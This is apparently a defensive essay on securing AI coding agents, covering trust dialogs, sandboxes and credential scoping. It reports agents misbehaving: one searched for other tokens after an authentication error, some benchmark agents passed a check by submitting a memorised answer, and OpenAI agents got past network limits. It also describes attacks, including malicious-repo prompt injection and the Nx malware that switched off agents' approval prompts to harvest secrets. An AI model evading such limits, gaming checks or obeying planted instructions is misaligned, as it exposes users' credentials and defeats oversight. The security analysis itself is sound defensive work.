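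OpenAI could deal with the Codex route by extending the review to MCP servers. A similar review would struggle with the Claude Code route because the setting changes which program an ordinary command finds, without starting anything itself. Anthropic could close that route by having Claude Code call Git from a fixed location, but other variables affect other programs. Datadog Security Labs points out that any program can treat part of its environment as code to run, so a blocklist of familiar variable names will always be incomplete.

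Attackers already exploit what happens after a developer trusts a project. Datadog Security Labs cites a campaign, described by Microsoft, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust malicious projects. VS Code then ran a task defined in the project. In another case, three malicious packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, installed Claude Code hooks that ran whenever the affected project was reopened. These cases are better evidence of risk than the GitSpawn demonstrations, which have no known victims. Fixing every flaw that takes effect before the trust dialog would not stop these attacks.

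Even at step 6, the model doesn't always act first. A repository can include skills, which are packaged instructions for a particular kind of task. Earlier work by Datadog Security Labs showed that a skill could run commands while the harness was still preparing the skill's text for the model. After that, the repository can affect the session in more familiar ways, through instructions the agent reads and tests and build scripts it runs.

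### What trusting a folder commits the user to

According to Adversa AI, Anthropic considers accepting the trust dialog to be consent to the project's full configuration. Under this policy, repository code violates the trust boundary only if it runs before the user accepts. Anthropic applied the policy in October 2025, when it treated MCP servers starting before the dialog as a vulnerability and delayed them until the user had accepted.

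Anthropic has given similar answers since. When the security firm Wiz reported misleading approval prompts, Anthropic called the case "outside our threat model", partly because the developer had chosen to trust the folder, according to The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026). Anthropic and Microsoft both cited workspace trust when they declined reports about the browsers built into their tools, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026). Some vendors are less strict about what happens before the trust dialog appears. xAI closed an earlier report of the Git problem in Grok Build as "informative".

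Anthropic's position is defensible. A developer who trusts a project usually then installs its packages, builds it and runs its tests, and any of these steps can run the authors' code. If they run with the same access as an MCP server, blocking the server at start-up delays an attack by only a few minutes. One clear boundary is also easier to test than a dozen partial ones. And when the repository belongs to their employer, developers can answer the dialog's question easily and usually correctly.

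The case is much weaker for a stranger's code. The user often opens such a project with an agent to find out what is in it, so the user has to answer the dialog before knowing enough to decide. Reading the files first is not enough. Datadog Security Labs lists hooks, skills, MCP servers, editor tasks, container settings, environment variables, start-up files and ordinary programs as places where an attacker can hide code. A reviewer has to check them all, because an attacker needs only one. Datadog provides a search for the common ones but warns that an empty result does not show that a project is safe.

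The argument that the user would run the code anyway also depends on where they meant to run it. If someone planned to run the tests in a sandbox, that doesn't mean they agreed to run an MCP server outside it.

Gal Weizman of Forever Security, who wrote up the browser flaws, told Help Net Security that an agent is unusable in a folder the user hasn't trusted, so everybody accepts the prompt, which in practice "provides zero protection to the user". He gave no figures for how often people accept, and some products remain usable after a refusal. But a dialog that appears for every new project, with acceptance already highlighted, is likely to make accepting a habit.

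Adversa AI has a narrower disagreement with Anthropic: it accepts where Anthropic draws the boundary but objects that users don't know what they are agreeing to. A more detailed dialog would address that objection. Listing MCP servers, as Gemini CLI does, would help a user who expected none, though it would help less if the attacker gave a server an ordinary name such as "linter". A more detailed dialog would not address Datadog Security Labs' objection, because nobody can list everything in a project that might cause code to run.

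Users can decide in a trust dialog whether code from this source may run with the session's access, but the dialog can't establish that the project is safe. They are better able to make that decision than to judge the project's safety, because they know whether it came from a colleague or from a recruiter who wrote yesterday, and they can find out what the session can reach. Datadog Security Labs recommends treating project trust like running the project's set-up script. By that standard, it may be right to trust a repository in a disposable environment without credentials, but not on a laptop logged in to a cloud account.

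### What a refusal should still allow

Refusing to trust a project is practical only if the agent can still do something useful afterwards. CoCo Desktop blocks the agent's chat in an untrusted folder, which gives anyone who wants to ask a question about the code a reason to trust the folder.

Mistral's Vibe is more useful after the user refuses to trust a project, because it ignores the project's configuration, prints a warning and continues under the user's own settings. Its trust dialog lists the configuration files it has detected, but Mistral says Vibe doesn't analyse them. AGENTS.md also requires trust, so a stranger's standing instructions don't take effect by default. However, if the user adds a second folder to the session, Vibe loads that folder's configuration without asking the user to trust it.

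The flaws above suggest that a restricted opening should meet the following conditions, although nobody has tested them together. The agent should be able to read, search and explain the files, including configuration files, as ordinary text. The harness should not apply that configuration or run any program stored in the repository, and it should find its own tools at fixed locations. Until the user trusts the folder, the harness should also either avoid Git or override every Git setting that could start a program.

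The condition on Git is easy to miss because some Git commands look harmless. By default, Vibe lists `git status` as a read-only command that needs no approval. GitSpawn exploited this kind of command in other agents. Manifold did not report a flaw in Vibe, but a harness can't treat `git status` as read-only unless it has first dealt with the repository's settings.

A user can ask an agent restricted in this way what the project would start if trusted. A hostile repository might contain text that leads the agent to omit something, so the harness should compile the list of declared servers, hooks and environment changes without using the model. The user could then accept only some of the items. Claude Code's older dialog offered a form of partial trust, with an option to trust the folder but not its MCP servers.

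Opening a project in restricted mode may also require turning off some of the user's own tools. If the user declines to trust a project, Vibe still applies their personal configuration, which can include MCP servers connected to private accounts. An agent that reads a stranger's README with access to those servers may have all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, even if it has loaded nothing from the project. When the code comes from a stranger, the harness should keep these servers off until the user asks for one by name.

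## Isolating the first run from the machine and the network

An agent in restricted mode can read and describe a project, but eventually the user will want to run it. Since reading the code can't show that it's safe, the first run should happen somewhere that bad code can do little harm.

### Code that arrives after the review

In June 2026, 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI systems, demonstrated an attack from a repository that contained no malicious payload. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a developer who asks Claude Code to get a newly cloned project running. The agent only follows the project's documentation, but the setup fetches the payload from a source the attacker controls, then runs it. The attacker gains an interactive session on the developer's machine with the developer's own access, including any keys and tokens in the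 environment, and could then install a way to get back in later.

Hall and Engelbrecht's claim that no scanner would ever catch this is a little too strong, because the repository did contain the code that fetched and ran the missing part, and a suspicious reviewer might have stopped there. But many legitimate installers also download and run code, so finding such a step doesn't show whether the project is hostile. The attacker can also change the download at any time without touching the repository, and so could supply something harmless during a review.

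Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* calls the attack a proof of concept. Hall and Engelbrecht don't report how often it works or which approval settings the developer used. They recommend that agents show the user everything a setup command will run, including the contents of scripts and anything those scripts download. This would help, but the download could change between the preview and the run, and someone new to the project may not be able to judge the code it shows.

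Isolation works even if nobody recognises the attack. A sandbox with no outside connections would have kept the harmful part from arriving. If the sandbox had network access but no private files or logins, the attacker would have gained a session with little to steal.

### Forms of isolation

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* compares the main ways of confining Claude Code, and other agents use similar methods. They differ mostly in how much of the agent they enclose:

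| Form | What it confines | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system limits on commands | Shell commands and the processes they start | File tools, MCP servers and hooks, which run directly on the machine |
| Operating-system limits on the whole agent | The harness, with its tools, MCP servers and hooks | The machine's own kernel, and any path or host the user allows |
| Container | The full development environment | The machine's kernel, and any folder the user shares |
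| Virtual machine | A full operating system with its own kernel | Any folder or service the user shares |
| Remote environment | A machine that someone else hosts | The repository and any account connected to the session |

The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the limits in the first two rows. It blocks a confined program from opening forbidden files or connections. Codex uses this method locally, with Seatbelt on macOS, and with bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux.

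Child processes inherit these limits, just as they inherit the developer's access, so hostile code can't escape them just by launching another program. If a shell can't reach the network, neither can the test runner it starts or a script that the test runner calls. OpenAI likewise applies Codex's rules on network destinations to every subprocess of a command.

A process inherits limits only from the program that started it. The harness starts MCP servers and hooks directly, outside the sandboxed command, so the command's limits don't apply to them. This is why Anthropic says its command sandbox is not enough on its own for unattended work. Running the whole agent inside the isolation boundary applies the limits to MCP servers and hooks too.

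A container gives the agent its own view of files and processes but shares the host machine's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let hostile code out. A careless setting can also undo the separation. People sometimes let an agent use the control socket of the host's Docker service so that it can build containers, but Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that this gives the agent full access to the user's environment. Docker's sandbox product avoids this by giving each agent a small virtual machine with its own kernel and Docker service.

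Inside that virtual machine, the agent can become administrator and install whatever it likes. Docker relies on the machine's boundary for protection. A few connections to the host still remain. Local MCP servers that the user registers through Docker's gateway run on the host, and programs in the sandbox can write text to the host's clipboard. Docker advises users who have run untrusted code to check the clipboard before pasting on the host.

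Remote environments keep the code off the developer's computer. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, each Claude Code cloud session gets a fresh virtual machine and a fresh clone of the repository. The session includes the repository's own hooks and MCP servers, because they are part of the clone, but not the user's personal instructions or locally configured MCP servers. A remote session therefore protects the developer's computer but doesn't prevent the project's hooks and MCP servers from running.

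For a stranger's code, a virtual machine or a remote session with no accounts connected is probably worth the extra effort. For an employer's code, a container is often enough, because the main risk is a mistake, such as the agent confusing two databases, rather than an attempt to exploit the kernel.

### Limits on files and the network

Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both file limits and network limits. An agent that can read private keys and reach the internet can send the keys out. If the agent can't use the network directly but can write anywhere, it may still be able to gain network access by altering a program outside the sandbox.

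File limits should cover reading as well as writing, since a sandbox can restrict one more than the other. Read-only access to the home folder stops an agent from damaging a saved login but not from copying it. The safest arrangement for a first run gives the sandbox a copy of the repository, the necessary tools, and nothing else from the developer's machine.

Network limits should also list what is allowed and refuse the rest. Docker's *Security model* describes an outbound policy that denies by default, and the University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI* advises users to start from default-deny and widen access deliberately. Docker sends outbound traffic through a proxy on the host, outside the agent's reach. It also applies the policy to name lookups, the requests that turn a host's name into its address. This matters because a lookup carries information between the sandbox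 and the outside even if no ordinary connection follows.

An agent restricted to a list of permitted hosts may still be able to leak data by sending it to an attacker's account on one of them. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a preset list of common dependency sites for Codex cloud, including GitHub, Google and Microsoft Azure. Developers need these sites, but anyone can open an account on them. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* says that researchers have demonstrated such leaks through this preset and that the routes still work. PromptArmor sells security services, but its warning is consistent with the hosts on the list.

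OpenAI also lets users restrict requests to HTTP methods meant for reading. This blocks ordinary uploads, although the URL of a read request can still carry a small amount of data. For a first run, allowing only a short list of package registries is better than using a general developer preset. Network limits can also fail. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its own agents had got past some of them.

### Installing first, then working offline

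Most projects need packages from the internet before they will build. The two-phase arrangement, as in the Codex cloud example above, downloads them first, then starts the agent with less network access or none. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* sets out what each phase can use:

| | Setup | Agent at work |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | Full access | Off by default; the user can allow listed domains or all of them |
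| Secrets | Available | Removed |
| Environment variables | Available | Still available |

The last row is easy to overlook. If a user saves a token as an ordinary variable instead of a secret, the agent can read it for the whole task.

Running setup first helps against prompt injection. Setup scripts use the network, but they run before the model starts reading the repository and choosing actions. Once the model is reading untrusted text, it has no network connection to send data out, unless the user has enabled one.

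Installation runs unfamiliar code, though. Packages can include installation scripts, and some are compiled during installation using their own build files. The attack in the 0DIN demonstration took place during setup. In Codex cloud, it would have reached a container rather than the developer's laptop, but during setup that container has access to both the internet and the user's secrets.

Cutting the network after setup doesn't remove anything harmful that setup installed. Codex keeps a copy of the prepared container for up to 12 hours to speed up later tasks, and on business plans everyone with access to the environment shares that copy. A bad package could also affect a colleague's task. OpenAI doesn't discuss this case, but the safe response to a suspect package is to end the task and reset the saved copy.

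Installation needs its own limits. Setup for a stranger's project should run without access to secrets, reach only the registries it needs, and use any exact package versions the project specifies. An employer's project may need a credential for a private registry, which should be separate from the developer's own login.

In Claude Code's cloud sessions, by contrast, the agent can by default reach package registries, GitHub and other listed domains throughout the session. This lets it install a missing package halfway through, but it also means the agent reads the project's text while those connections are open. Setting the session's network access to "None" doesn't block GitHub traffic, which goes through a separate proxy, or traffic to MCP connectors, which goes through Anthropic's servers. A user who wants an agent with no outside effects also has to disconnect the MCP connectors.

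When an offline agent finds that a dependency is missing, the harness can pause the agent, fetch that package, close the network and let the agent continue. This is a stricter version of stage 3 in the table of stages, because the model never runs while the connection is open.

### Edits that leave through a shared folder

A sandbox is useful only if the developer can get the agent's work, usually edited files, out of it. The simplest way is to share the project folder, so that the agent and the developer work on the same copy. Docker's sandbox does this by default when the user runs its main command in a project, so each change appears on the developer's machine as soon as the agent writes it.

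The agent can then affect the machine without breaking out of the sandbox, as in the earlier case of a planted build script that the developer runs later. Build scripts are only one route. Docker lists several kinds of file that can run during ordinary work:

- Git hooks, which run when the developer commits or pushes.
- Build files, which run during a build or an installation.
- Editor settings, which can start tasks when the developer opens the project.
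- Settings for coding agents, which can define hooks and startup commands.
- Build-server configuration, which runs after a push, on a different machine.

Docker therefore tells users to treat these edits like a pull request from "an untrusted contributor" and to review them before trusting them on the host. An agent that has read a hostile repository may be following an attacker's instructions, so the files it writes aren't trustworthy just because the user requested the work or the agent ran in a sandbox.

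People usually review changes with Git's diff, but it misses Git hooks, which sit in a folder that Git doesn't track. Docker tells users to check that folder separately. A less obvious gap is that a project file can be a hard link, which is a second name for a file stored elsewhere on the disk. If the agent edits it through the shared folder, the file outside the project changes too.

Some sandboxes protect the most dangerous files, as Codex does with its read-only folders. Anthropic's tool for sandboxing the whole agent blocks writes to Git hooks and the project's list of MCP servers. But on Linux it sets its list of blocked paths when it starts, so it doesn't cover a repository that the agent clones later. It also can't block writes to every file that might run, because an agent often has to edit the build files to do its job.

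Working on a separate copy avoids most of this. In Docker's clone mode, the agent can read the original repository but makes its changes in a private clone inside the virtual machine. The changes don't reach the developer's files until the developer fetches and merges them. This gives the developer a definite point at which to review the changes, before an editor or build tools can pick them up.

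In clone mode, the agent can read everything in the original folder, including files that Git ignores, where developers often keep passwords. This hardly matters for a stranger's project, but for an employer's project the developer should first move those files elsewhere, or start the sandbox with no shared folder and clone the repository inside it.

### What restrictions cost in finished work

Isolation gets in the way of honest work too. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured by how much. They built Boundary-Bench, which adds restrictions to Terminal-Bench 2.1, an existing set of 89 command-line tasks. The restrictions fall along three axes:

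- Network: a proxy permits 205 developer sites and refuses all others.
- Files: the agent can write only to its workspace, temporary folders and the harness's own folders. It can still read everything.
- Privilege: the agent runs as an ordinary user and has no way to become administrator (root, in Linux terms).

The study compared three policy levels. At the open level, the agent ran as root with full network access and a writable filesystem. The non-root level removed administrator rights and changed almost nothing else. The strict level, which the paper calls "NIST-derived high" after a US government catalogue of security controls, added the network and file limits and restricted privileges further.

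Davidovich and colleagues tested twelve pairs of model and harness, running every task three times at each level. The costs below are for one pass through all 89 tasks:

| Model and harness | Success, open | Success, non-root | Success, strict | Cost, open | Cost, non-root | Cost, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | $46 | $50 | $59 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | $25 | $29 | $30 |
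| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | $13 | $14 | $15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | $114 | $136 | $138 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | $123 | $147 | $164 |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | $316 | $318 | $375 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | $215 | $213 | $290 |
| Kimi K3, Terminus-2 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | $25 | $32 | $37 |
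| GLM-5.2, Terminus-2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | $30 | $36 | $39 |
| Qwen3.7 Max, Terminus-2 | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | $20 | $30 | $27 |
| MiniMax M3, Terminus-2 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | $19 | $35 | $26 |
| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | $46 | $82 | $123 |

Every agent succeeded less often and cost more at the strict level than at the open one. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost rose by 167.3 percent. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 points, while its cost rose by 21.4 percent. These results depend on the harness as well as the model. When the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna in Grok Build instead of Codex, its success rate at the open level fell from 71.9 to 34.5 percent.

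Most of the drop in success came from removing administrator rights. The average success rate across the twelve agents fell from 73.7 percent at the open level to 61.4 percent at the non-root level, and then to 59.4 percent at the strict level. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to limit network access, although the study didn't test network limits alone.

Boundary-Bench also suggests a way to avoid much of this drawback. Every run, even at the open level, took place in a disposable cloud sandbox. A designer could let the agent keep administrator rights inside such a sandbox, as Docker does, and put the network limits outside it, where the agent can't remove them. Boundary-Bench did not test this combination.

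Seven of the tasks were impossible at the strict level. Six required writing to a protected location, and one needed a file from a blocked site. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5 to 65.1 percent. The agents rarely gave up. Of the extra failures, about 59 percent were runs that used up their time and 37 percent were wrong solutions. (In 13 trials, agents "passed" the task with the blocked file by submitting the expected number, possibly from memory. The checker looked only for that number.)

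The researchers also ran GPT-5.6 Luna on two tasks, with 100 runs of each task at the open level and 100 at the strict level. Median cost roughly tripled from open to strict on both tasks, while success held steady at about 84 percent on one and fell from 90 to 29 percent on the other. Nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building tools from source or finding substitute data. This persistence is useful in a benchmark but could be a risk with unfamiliar code, because an agent that can't reach a package's official source may install a copy from somewhere less trustworthy.

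The losses were fairly predictable from whether the benchmark's own reference solution still worked under the strict policy. It did for 50 tasks, and the agents' success on these barely changed, from 73.8 to 71.8 percent. For 32 tasks, the reference solution broke and the researchers had to write another that complied. Success on these fell from 70.3 to 54.5 percent. A team could similarly run a project's documented build in the sandbox before starting the agent. If the build fails because of a limit, someone can supply the missing tool or adjust the limit before the agent spends hours looking for a workaround.

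The agents also had no warning of the restrictions and met them only as ordinary errors. Telling the agents in advance where they could install software and which hosts they could reach might save some of the wasted effort, though the study did not try this. The strict results are slightly too pessimistic because the original checkers rejected valid solutions on two tasks. With only three trials per task, small differences between agents mean little. The study measured how much the restrictions hindered the agents, not whether the restrictions would stop an attack.

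### What crosses the boundary anyway

A sandbox confines code, but a valid credential inside it still works on services outside. If an agent in a virtual machine holds a token that can delete branches, and the network policy lets it reach the source host, the host will accept a deletion request just as it would from the developer's laptop. OpenAI advises keeping third-party credentials out of the agent's environment, because code the agent generates can read a key placed there.

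A sandbox can have access to some credentials that the developer didn't deliberately share. By default, Docker forwards the developer's SSH agent, a helper program that proves the developer's identity to servers and code-hosting services. The private keys stay on the developer's machine, but any program in the sandbox can use the SSH agent to log in with them. The developer should turn this forwarding off before running a stranger's code.

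Anthropic points out that prompts and the files Claude reads go to the model's provider with or without a sandbox, so isolation doesn't keep the code private from the provider. An employer that does not allow its source code to leave the company needs to resolve this conflict before the agent opens the repository.

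## Developer credentials, cloud sessions and secret stores

A sandbox that excludes the developer's home folder also excludes most of the developer's credentials. That works for running a stranger's code, but an agent working on an employer's service will eventually have to fetch a private package, read a log or push a branch. The quickest way to allow that is to let the agent use the credentials already on the developer's machine.

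An agent should not inherit a developer's logins by default, even when the developer trusts the code. It can work under the same access rules as the developer without holding the developer's credentials, and most tasks need only a small part of what those credentials allow. Letting the agent use a full login is occasionally worth it, but the developer should first know what that login gives access to.

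### What an agent inherits

Teams tend to count only the credentials they deliberately gave the agent. Permit.io's *Coding Agent Sandboxes Don't Solve Credential Authorization*, written by the head of a company that sells authorisation software, also lists logged-in command-line tools, open browser sessions and MCP servers. The table below gives a fuller inventory with typical lifetimes, which an organisation's settings can change considerably.

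| Inherited access | What it reaches | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Git credential helper, which supplies a saved login when Git needs one | Every repository the developer's account can read or change | Until the saved token expires or someone revokes it |
| SSH agent | Every server and code host that accepts the developer's keys | While the keys are loaded; the keys themselves often never expire |
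| Cloud command-line session | Everything the developer's cloud roles allow, perhaps in several accounts | Hours for a single sign-on session; indefinitely for a saved access key |
| Cluster settings, which hold logins for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines | Every cluster in the settings file, sometimes including production | Minutes to a year or more, depending on the type of login |
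| Package-registry token | Private packages, and publishing if the token allows it | Days to years |
| Browser session | Any site where the developer is signed in | Days or weeks, often renewed by use |
| Environment file, where a project keeps settings such as passwords | Whatever its keys open, often a database or a paid service | Until someone replaces the keys |
| Connected MCP server | The account behind the connection | Until someone disconnects it, if the server renews its own access |

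An access token's lifetime can be misleading, because a cloud tool may store a longer-lived token beside it for renewals. Even if the access token lasts only an hour, a program that can read both tokens has access for as long as the longer-lived one lasts.

Browser sessions give access to more than people expect because they often include email. Permit.io cites engineers in a public discussion of Claude Code who worried less about deleted files than about an agent with access to an inbox, which can receive password-reset messages for other accounts.

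An agent can receive some credentials without reading any files. A new process normally receives a copy of its parent's environment variables, and developers often keep API keys there. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), a paper on coding harnesses, notes that child processes receive cloud and AI keys because the harness does not remove them. According to *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), many frameworks also run skills, a type of add-on, directly in the user's environment, where they can read those variables and the usual cloud login files without anyone approving each credential.

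GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) gives an idea of how much there is to find. GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting leaked secrets, analysed data that the Shai-Hulud 2 malware had stolen from 6,943 machines in late 2025. The data contained 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as shell profiles, build outputs and tool caches. (59 percent of the machines were build servers, so the figures are only a rough guide to laptops.)

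With that many copies, hiding a list of well-known credential files is not enough. The macOS sandbox in *Aegis OS* (2026), a proposed system for running several coding agents at once, blocks reads of named files, including those that hold registry, Git and vault logins. Another part of the design keeps credential files in the home folder out of the sandbox wherever the developer put them, so it also covers copies that nobody thought to list.

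Neither approach helps with secrets inside the project. GitGuardian found at least one hardcoded secret in 32.2 percent of the internal repositories it monitored in 2025, compared with 5.6 percent of public ones. The internal repositories presumably belong mostly to its customers, so the share may differ elsewhere. Even so, an agent with only read access to an employer's repository may already have a working database password. A team can run a secret scanner on the repository before the agent's first prompt and replace any secrets it finds.

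Connected MCP servers give an agent more places to find credentials. In GitGuardian's data, 28 percent of incidents arose entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence, where people paste keys while fixing something urgent. An agent connected to a team's chat can therefore read credentials that nobody meant to give it.

### Access that changes while the agent runs

A user can restrict an agent carefully and still widen its access later by opening another program. Huang (2026) describes this happening on his own machine in *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials*.

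Huang ran the agent OpenClaw around the clock on a Raspberry Pi. He gave it a GitHub token for the one repository it was to work on. He connected to the Pi through VS Code on his main computer, with forwarding of his SSH keys switched off.

To test the arrangement, he asked the agent to copy an unrelated private repository. It tried and failed, as he expected. He later reconnected VS Code to work on something else, then made the same request. This time the agent copied the repository.

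The agent's extra access came through VS Code's Git credential helper. While the editor was connected, the helper offered Huang's GitHub login through a socket, a local connection point that any process under his user ID could use, including one the agent controlled. Huang attributes the helper's presence to his being signed in to GitHub Copilot. Nobody had approved new access or changed a setting, and the agent's own token still covered just one repository.

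This is one person's set-up, and he asked the agent to make the attempt, so it doesn't show how often agents find such access by accident. But the mechanism is general, and Huang expects the same of SSH agents, cloud sessions, Docker logins and cluster settings, because their designers assumed short sessions with a person present.

Huang suggests signing out of Copilot on the agent's machine or running agents and doing development work on separate machines, and calls every option a compromise. Giving the agent its own operating-system user would probably also have worked, because the socket was open to processes running under his user ID. His first test passed only because the editor was closed, so users should test any fix while logged in to everything they normally use.

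If the agent inherits access, its permissions depend on what the developer happens to have open, and the harness can't keep any stage fixed.

### The case for inheriting and the case against

Letting an agent inherit the developer's credentials has advantages. It needs no set-up, so a developer with a failing test can start at once instead of waiting for an administrator to create a role. The organisation's existing access rules also still apply, so if the developer can't delete the production database, the agent can't either.

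Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, treat this reuse of existing rules as a requirement for any agent authorisation system. An agent can take too many kinds of action for anyone to write a new rule for each, so they want an employee's assistant to be able to inherit the employee's rights to documents without the company rebuilding its policy.

The agent can also reproduce the developer's problem. For example, if a package download fails for a new employee because her account is missing from a group, an agent with its own account might download the package and report that nothing is wrong.

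A developer's login covers their whole job, but a task needs only a small part of that access. An agent can go looking for the rest, as one in Anthropic's incident log did when it searched for other tokens after an authentication error. Anthropic blocks such searches in auto mode because the tokens could belong to a different task, and its default rules also forbid scanning credential stores for usable tokens. Another agent uploaded a GitHub token, a mistake that would have been much less serious if the token had covered only one repository for one hour.

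Inherited access also obscures who did what. If an agent deletes a branch with the developer's login, the source host's log shows that the developer deleted it. Ibrahim and Li therefore require agents to have their own identities and never impersonate users.

A credential usually stays valid after the task ends. An agent may need a key for twenty minutes, but a copy left in a log or cache works until someone revokes the key, and often nobody does. GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that more than 64 percent still worked in January 2026.

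Most of the advantages don't depend on sharing a login. Ibrahim and Li add their rules for agents to the organisation's existing ones, and a request has to satisfy both. The agent therefore has no more access than the user, and normally less. Permit.io describes the result as the intersection of the person's permissions, the task's scope, the rules for that kind of action and a time limit. An engineer who can't merge into production can't get an agent to do it. Ibrahim and Li support their design with proofs and speed tests on synthetic data, rather than a trial with working developers.

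Without credentials, an agent can't reproduce some failures, but this problem is limited. The new employee can run the failing download herself and give the agent the error message. If that isn't enough, she can let the agent use her registry login for one command, which is better than giving it access to her whole account for the afternoon.

The remaining objection is set-up time, since someone has to create the agent's identity and decide what it may do. A team can do this once for each service and reuse it, but it may not be worth the effort for a single developer on a small project. In that case, running the agent with no credentials takes less work than giving it a shared login.

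### Malware that borrowed installed agents

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a build tool with about six million installs a week. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* gives the maintainers' account. The attackers had stolen the token that Nx used to publish to npm, and the malicious versions stayed available for four hours. When installed, these versions searched the user's machine for secrets and tried to get installed AI tools to help. They then uploaded the results to a public repository, using the GitHub command-line tool that the victim had already logged in to.

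The malware searched for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. It switched off approval prompts when starting any it found, then instructed them to list files likely to hold secrets. It didn't need to exploit a flaw in the agents because they were already signed in and could read whatever the developer could.

GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025) counted 2,349 different secrets, about half of them still valid, in 1,079 of the public repositories. The AI agents that the malware used contributed rather little. GitGuardian found that the malware targeted AI tools on 366 systems and that the tools produced the requested list on 95 of them. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that the agents succeeded in under a quarter of cases. The 20,000 or so files taken through them contained fewer than 100 valid secrets. The malware found most of the secrets by directly reading environment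 variables and saved tokens.

GitGuardian suggests that many agents refused to take part, and Wiz found that Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. But almost a quarter of the Gemini attempts failed because Gemini CLI stays within its working folder by default. Other attempts failed because the account had no credit, the tool was badly configured, or the agent searched only the Nx folder. The attackers also kept rewording their request. Because so many of the failures had other causes, a user shouldn't count on a model to refuse.

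The attackers did the most damage with GitHub tokens. In a second wave, they used stolen tokens to make victims' private repositories public. GitGuardian counted 10,767 repositories and Wiz more than 6,700, from at least 480 accounts. Almost 90 percent of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub had taken down the first repositories. Tokens that expired after an hour would have been useless by then. The share of leaked tokens that still worked fell to about 5 percent only after GitHub cancelled tokens in bulk.

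Any package running on a developer's machine can use a coding agent that is signed in there, even when no session is open. Docker's *AI Coding Agent Horror Stories* draws this conclusion to promote Docker's own sandbox, but the point holds whichever vendor's sandbox is used. If the developer installed and signed in to the agent only inside a sandbox, malware on the host could not use it this way.

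### Giving the agent its own credentials

The first step is to give the agent a separate identity, such as its own account on the source host or an app that the organisation registers for it. The log can then show which agent acted and for whom. A separate identity is little improvement if its key is permanent. Among customers of GitGuardian's platform for managing such identities, 60.4 percent of policy problems were secrets kept longer than they should have been.

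The token should cover only the repository in question. GitHub offers fine-grained tokens for this, and a GitHub App can issue one-hour tokens for chosen repositories. Fine-grained tokens seem to be uncommon. GitGuardian's list of working credentials from the Shai-Hulud 2 machines has 581 ordinary personal access tokens and 104 fine-grained ones.

The operations a credential allows matter as much as the repositories it covers. Reading code, pushing a branch and merging it are separate permissions, and an agent that has just opened a project needs at most read access. Often it needs no credential, because the developer can clone the repository with their own login and start the agent on the copy.

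Write access can also reach beyond the repository. In the Nx attack, the attackers obtained a token that could write to the project's repository. They used it to change and run a script in the publishing pipeline, which sent them the npm token. A token for one repository should therefore not include permission to change or start its pipelines.

For a cloud account, the equivalent is a role that can read named resources and change nothing. The best way to obtain one is to exchange a signed identity token, so that nobody has to store a cloud key for the agent at all:

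1. The platform that runs the agent issues a signed token stating which agent this is, which repository it is working on and who started it. The token expires within minutes.
2. A credential broker outside the sandbox sends the token to the cloud provider.
3. The provider checks the signature and compares the token's contents with a rule that an administrator wrote in advance, for example that agents working on the billing repository may use the billing test role.
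4. If they match, the provider returns a temporary credential for that role.
5. The credential expires. If the task is still running, the broker asks for another.

OpenID Connect is a common standard for such tokens. The Nx maintainers adopted it after the attack, so there is no longer a stored publishing token to steal.

The exchange is only as safe as the rule in step 3. SC Media's *Nx npm supply chain hack weaponized to breach cloud environment* describes how one group used keys stolen in the Nx attack to enter a company's GitHub repository, then moved into its build pipeline and generated temporary credentials for its Amazon cloud account. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026), the attackers abused the OpenID Connect trust between the pipeline and the cloud, and went from a developer's machine to full administrator access in under 72 hours. Short credential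 lifetimes don't help much against an attacker who controls the program that requests new credentials. A narrow role would have limited what each credential could do, and Google Cloud cites the case as a reason for least privilege in automated pipelines.

Ibrahim and Li point out that a service fixes a token's scope when it issues the token, but an agent may come up with actions that nobody listed. For instance, permission to edit issues might cover both correcting one label and closing every issue in the project. They also note that scoped tokens become clumsy when one agent passes work to another, because each handover may need another token nested inside the previous one.

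### A one-hour role and an administrator's session

Suppose a developer joins a team and starts a twelve-hour administrator session in its cloud account at 9:00. At 10:00, she asks an agent why one service in the test environment keeps restarting. The agent could use her session, or a role that can read that service's logs and status for an hour. At 10:20, hostile code in a dependency copies whichever credential the agent is using.

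| | Administrator's session | One-hour read-only role |
|---|---|---|
| Can read | Everything in the account | One service's logs and status |
| Can change | Everything in the account | Nothing |
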